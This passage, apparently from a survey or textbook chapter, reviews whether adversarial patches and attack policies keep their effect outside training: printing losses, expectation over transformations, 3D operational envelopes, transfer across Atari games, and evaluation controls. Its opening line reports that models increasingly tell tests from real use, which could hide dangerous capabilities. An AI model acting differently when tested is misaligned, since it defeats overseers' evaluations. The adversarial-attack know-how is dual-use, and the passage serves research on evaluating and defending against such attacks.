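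The victim may also behave differently once testing ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

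## Does success in training survive deployment?

An attack can succeed on every test image and still fail when deployed. Attackers often train on digital images or in a simulator, but want to fool a camera in the street or an agent in a different system. Researchers have studied this problem most with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker attaches to an object. A patch's pixels can take any colour, so the usual limit is on its area instead of ε. A patch is a fixed picture and the bird generator is a network, but the attacker trains both in advance and hopes they will work in new conditions.

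### What happens to a printed patch

Most patch studies target object detectors, programs that draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each box a confidence score from 0 to 1. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) trained patches to hide a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant from two detectors. They tested each patch digitally, then printed it on a roughly $35,000 industrial printer and photographed it on the object from half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patches and 0.90 with the printed ones, so the patches lost more than three quarters of their effect when printed.

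One detector's confidence score for the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch and to 0.58 with the printed one. Its score for the potted plant fell from 0.81 to 0.25 with the digital patch but rose to 0.87 with the printed one. If a system ignored every detection below 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in two of the ten tests and the printed ones in none. The tests did not include a plain sticker of the same size, so even the small effect that survived printing may come from covering part of the object.

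Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate print colours and noise in the photographs. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of its printed copy. This figure counts a barely visible change the same as a large one, and 78.26% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the changes is better evidence. The largest change in any pixel averaged 221 of 255 levels for the printed patches, compared with 75 for the repeated photographs.

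A printer can't produce every colour that a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could produce, then allowed only printable colours during training. In simulation, this restriction raised the attack's success on three of six models that label each pixel of an aerial image, compared with a patch that used an evenly spaced set of colours.

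Fine detail disappears at a distance because each camera pixel averages a larger area. A fine black-and-white chequerboard, for example, looks grey from far away. One decal in the aerial study was two metres wide and held a pattern 256 cells across, but each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground. The decal therefore spanned about 36 pixels, and each pixel averaged a block about seven cells wide. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, trained patches made of larger areas of uniform colour, which should survive this averaging better. In most of their physical tests, these patches hid people better than an earlier design.

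Motion blur mixes neighbouring colours, and lighting changes colour and contrast. Viewpoint changes the patch's apparent shape. For example, a flat square turned 60° away from the camera looks half as wide.

### Training over many conditions

Athalye and colleagues introduced a standard remedy, expectation over transformations, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker trains the patch to work on average over a chosen distribution of conditions. If δ is the patch, training looks for the δ that maximises

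E[ℓ(f(t(x, δ)), y)], with x drawn from D and t drawn from T

x is an image of a scene, t is a set of conditions such as angle, distance and brightness, and t(x, δ) is the image with the patch added under those conditions. As before, f is the model, y the correct answer and ℓ the loss. Each training step draws random values of t, averages the gradient over them and adjusts the patch.

Athalye and colleagues treated 3D rendering as one of the transformations, which let them design a pattern for a whole object. They printed a toy turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the turtle withstood changes in rotation, position, lighting and viewpoint to a reasonable extent.

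The method helps only as far as T covers the conditions that the patch will meet. Suppose a patch works 80% of the time from straight ahead, 60% of the time from 30° to the side and never from 60°. If training draws the first two angles equally often, the average success rate is 70%. But if a real camera views the object from straight ahead 20% of the time, from 30° 30% of the time and from 60° 50% of the time, the patch works only 34% of the time. Further training on the first two angles could raise the 70% average without improving the patch's success from 60°.

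The earlier total variation bound also applies here, with conditions in place of images. The total variation distance between the training and real distributions of angles is 0.5, so success can fall by at most 50 points, and in this example it falls by 36.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how much the range of training conditions matters. They trained each patch from one view of an object and then moved a virtual camera around it. Patches trained without varied conditions almost never worked from other positions. Training on a wide range of conditions helped a lot, but widening the range further gave no consistent gain. Most of the improvement came from geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective. From most positions, patches trained only with blur, noise and image compression, or only with reduced camera quality, almost never worked.

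An attacker who can't predict the conditions an attack will meet could train it under those conditions. Biton and colleagues did this by projecting a pattern onto an object, photographing the result, updating the pattern and repeating the process. In one example, a detector's confidence in a cup was 1.0 with no patch, 0.4 with a digital patch and 1.0 with the printed one, but it failed to detect the cup under the projected pattern. This is a physical version of adapting an attack with feedback from its target. The object must be stationary and have a suitable surface, preferably a light-colored one, and the attacker has to keep a projector pointed at it.

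### Why patch studies disagree

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that how well a patch's digital results carried over to real aerial images depended on where the patch was. They compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by an average of 86% and the roof patch by 73%. In real images taken from about 40 metres up, the roof patch reduced average confidence by 66% to 80%, depending on the light, the car and whether it was moving. The strips reduced it by only 25% and 57% in two tests.

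The digital and physical figures use slightly different formulas, but the roof patch seems to have lost little effectiveness when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that the patch stayed aligned with the car and in view, while the strips had to be placed precisely. They cite an earlier study by Du and colleagues (2022) for the physical figures, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong carry-over. The researchers trained one patch against two detectors, with random changes in crop, angle and colour. On a standard collection of digital photographs, average detection accuracy was 28.3% with the patch, compared with 50.5% with a plain white patch. The trained patch also worked on a third detector not used in training, where the corresponding figures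 were 32.1% and 52.1%.

They then printed the patch, photographed it indoors and outdoors, and concluded that it "consistently achieves high attack success rates". They support this with example pictures but give no physical success rate or number of trials. The digital results are good evidence that the patch transfers between detectors, but the physical claim is hard to weigh against the large loss that Biton and colleagues measured.

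Robot-control models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an adversarial patch on one such model and used it against a related one. The second model normally completed 98.25% of its tasks, but the patch cut this to 5.75% in what the researchers call the simulated setting and 40.25% in the physical setting.

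In this comparison, "physical" means that the surrogate was trained on recordings of real robots. The victim performed its tasks in a simulator in both settings. The gap between 5.75% and 40.25% therefore reflects a change of surrogate and training data, much like the mismatches in image classification, and doesn't show how well a patch works once printed.

Several differences in design could explain why the studies that did use prints disagree. The roof patch was more than a metre long and covered much of the roof, and Woo and Lee varied its scale, rotation, brightness and contrast in training. Biton and colleagues used the default settings of a software library. Both teams trained against the detector they later tested, which favours the attacker. Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches on detectors they hadn't trained against. Some of these patches transferred well digitally, but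 they describe the physical results as "not good enough to be reported".

The choice of measure can even reverse a result. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and other effects to the training images and concluded that this didn't help, because the resulting patches reduced confidence less. But they also measured overall detection accuracy, which the patches trained with weather lowered more in all six comparisons. For the roof patch on unaltered images, accuracy was 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without it.

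Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed decals, but their physical test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack. The attack succeeded only 12.1% of the time in simulation, and the physical test put an upper limit of 13.3% on the true success rate, which is compatible with anything from total failure to no loss.

### Mapping where a patch works

Readers can't always tell from a single success rate where a patch works and where it fails. Yuan and Zhang propose measuring a patch's operational envelope, the set of conditions in which it succeeds. They photograph a real scene from many positions and build a 3D model of it out of small, partly transparent blobs of colour. They then attach the patch to an object in the model and render the scene from other positions. This gives them much of the control they would have in a simulator while they test the patch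 in a copy of a real place.

To check the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They tested the patches on the same classifier they had used to train them. They compared the real results with their 3D renders and with the common shortcut of warping the patch and pasting it onto an image. The table gives attack success rates for some of the conditions.

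| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Real photographs | Pasted patch | 3D render |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All conditions | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

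Tests with pasted patches overestimated success by 6 points on average, but the errors were much larger in some conditions. At close range and a steep angle, the tests predicted that the attack would work 60% of the time, but it almost never did. A pasted patch can remain easy to see at angles where a real one would nearly disappear.

The 3D renders were much closer in most conditions, but they overestimated success by about 17 points at three metres or more. Yuan and Zhang think errors in the 3D model matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They therefore rely mainly on short and medium distances.

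In the real-world tests, patches viewed at steep angles worked far more often from one to three metres away than from under one metre, possibly because the two groups of photographs showed different objects. With only seven scenes, one unusual object could have a large effect on the results.

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Patches that worked from the training view often failed after fairly small changes in position. In the driving scenes, moving the camera in one direction could weaken the attack much more than moving it the same amount in the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Two detectors were also vulnerable at different points along the same route. The tests left out weather, shadows and motion blur, and they used only cameras, whereas many self-driving systems also have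 radar or laser sensors.

### Moving attack policies

An attack policy can lose its effect without any printing or photography. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) trained attackers to choose when to disturb the screen images that a game-playing agent receives. The disturbance itself came from a standard per-image attack with full access to the agent, so the attacker only had to learn good timing. They scored each attacker by

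½(s − a) + ½l

where s is the share of disturbances that change the agent's action, a is the share of frames that the attacker disturbs, and l is the agent's shortfall from the best possible game score, as a fraction of the whole scoring range. In one test on Pong, an attacker disturbed 4% of frames, changed the agent's action 98% of the time and left it with a shortfall of 0.77, for a score of about 0.86.

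The researchers then moved each attacker to four other Atari games without retraining. Each row of the table is one attacker.

| Trained on | Used on Pong | Seaquest | Boxing | Ms. Pac-Man | Fishing Derby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Seaquest | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Boxing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
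| Fishing Derby | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues report losses of up to 90% and conclude that an attacker needs fine-tuning or retraining in a new game. They also see some transfer, because several attackers still scored around 0.5.

Some of that apparent transfer may come from how the attacks were scored. Without an attack, the Pong agent averaged 17.91 points on a scale from −21 to 21, which is short of the maximum by 0.07 of the scale. An attacker that did nothing would therefore score about 0.04, which is what the attackers from Seaquest and Fishing Derby scored. Those two also had identical scores in Boxing and in Ms. Pac-Man, as would be expected if they did nothing there either. If so, 0.48 is the score for no attack in Ms. Pac-Man, and the other newcomers' scores of 0.50 and 0.51 show almost no effect.

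An attacker can also score near 0.5 by attacking all the time. If it disturbed every frame and changed every action, it could score at most 0.5, even if it ruined the agent's game completely. The attackers from Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man seem to have kept some effect in Pong, Boxing and Fishing Derby, where they scored well above the attackers that looked idle. But the scores alone don't show whether they kept their timing or attacked constantly.

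Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) found in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* that attack agents transferred from one network simulator to another won 45.2% of episodes in the new simulator, compared with 60.5% in the original. In emulated deployments, the transferred agents' mix of action types had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085 from that of native policies. This divergence measures how similarly the agents behaved, but not how often they succeeded.

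### What a deployment test should report

A convincing test has to state the conditions it covers and give results for each. Bagley and colleagues built a repeatable test of this kind for patches that hide people from a detector. They placed a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six people and photographed them from 2 to 9 metres, up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down. The screen let them swap patches without moving anything, but it also left out the colour errors that printing introduces. The patches tended to weaken with distance, but their effect sometimes rose or fell sharply from one distance to the next, which a test at only one or two distances could easily have missed.

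Tests of an attack also need results without it, because models make mistakes on their own. The detector in the cut-out tests became less confident at longer distances even when the screen was blank. Yuan and Zhang account for such mistakes by subtracting the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one.

That subtraction still attributes to the patch any harm that an ordinary sticker would do, so a test also needs a random pattern of the same size in the same place. In the digital tests by Woo and Lee, detection accuracy was 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with the trained patch. The random pattern alone caused 36 of the 50 percentage points of lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues also found that most of the raw success against their detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. For attacks on a policy, the equivalent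 control is an attacker that acts as often as the trained one but at random times.

A run of failed attacks, like red-teaming that finds nothing, only puts an upper limit on the success rate. After 21 independent failures without a success, the 95% upper confidence limit is still 13.3%, and getting it below 1% would take 299 failures.

Video frames are a poor substitute for separate trials because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. The physical data in Woo and Lee consist of 7,351 frames, but at 25 frames per second that is less than five minutes of video, with three cars in two places. The numbers of cars, prints and separate recordings better indicate how much evidence there is.
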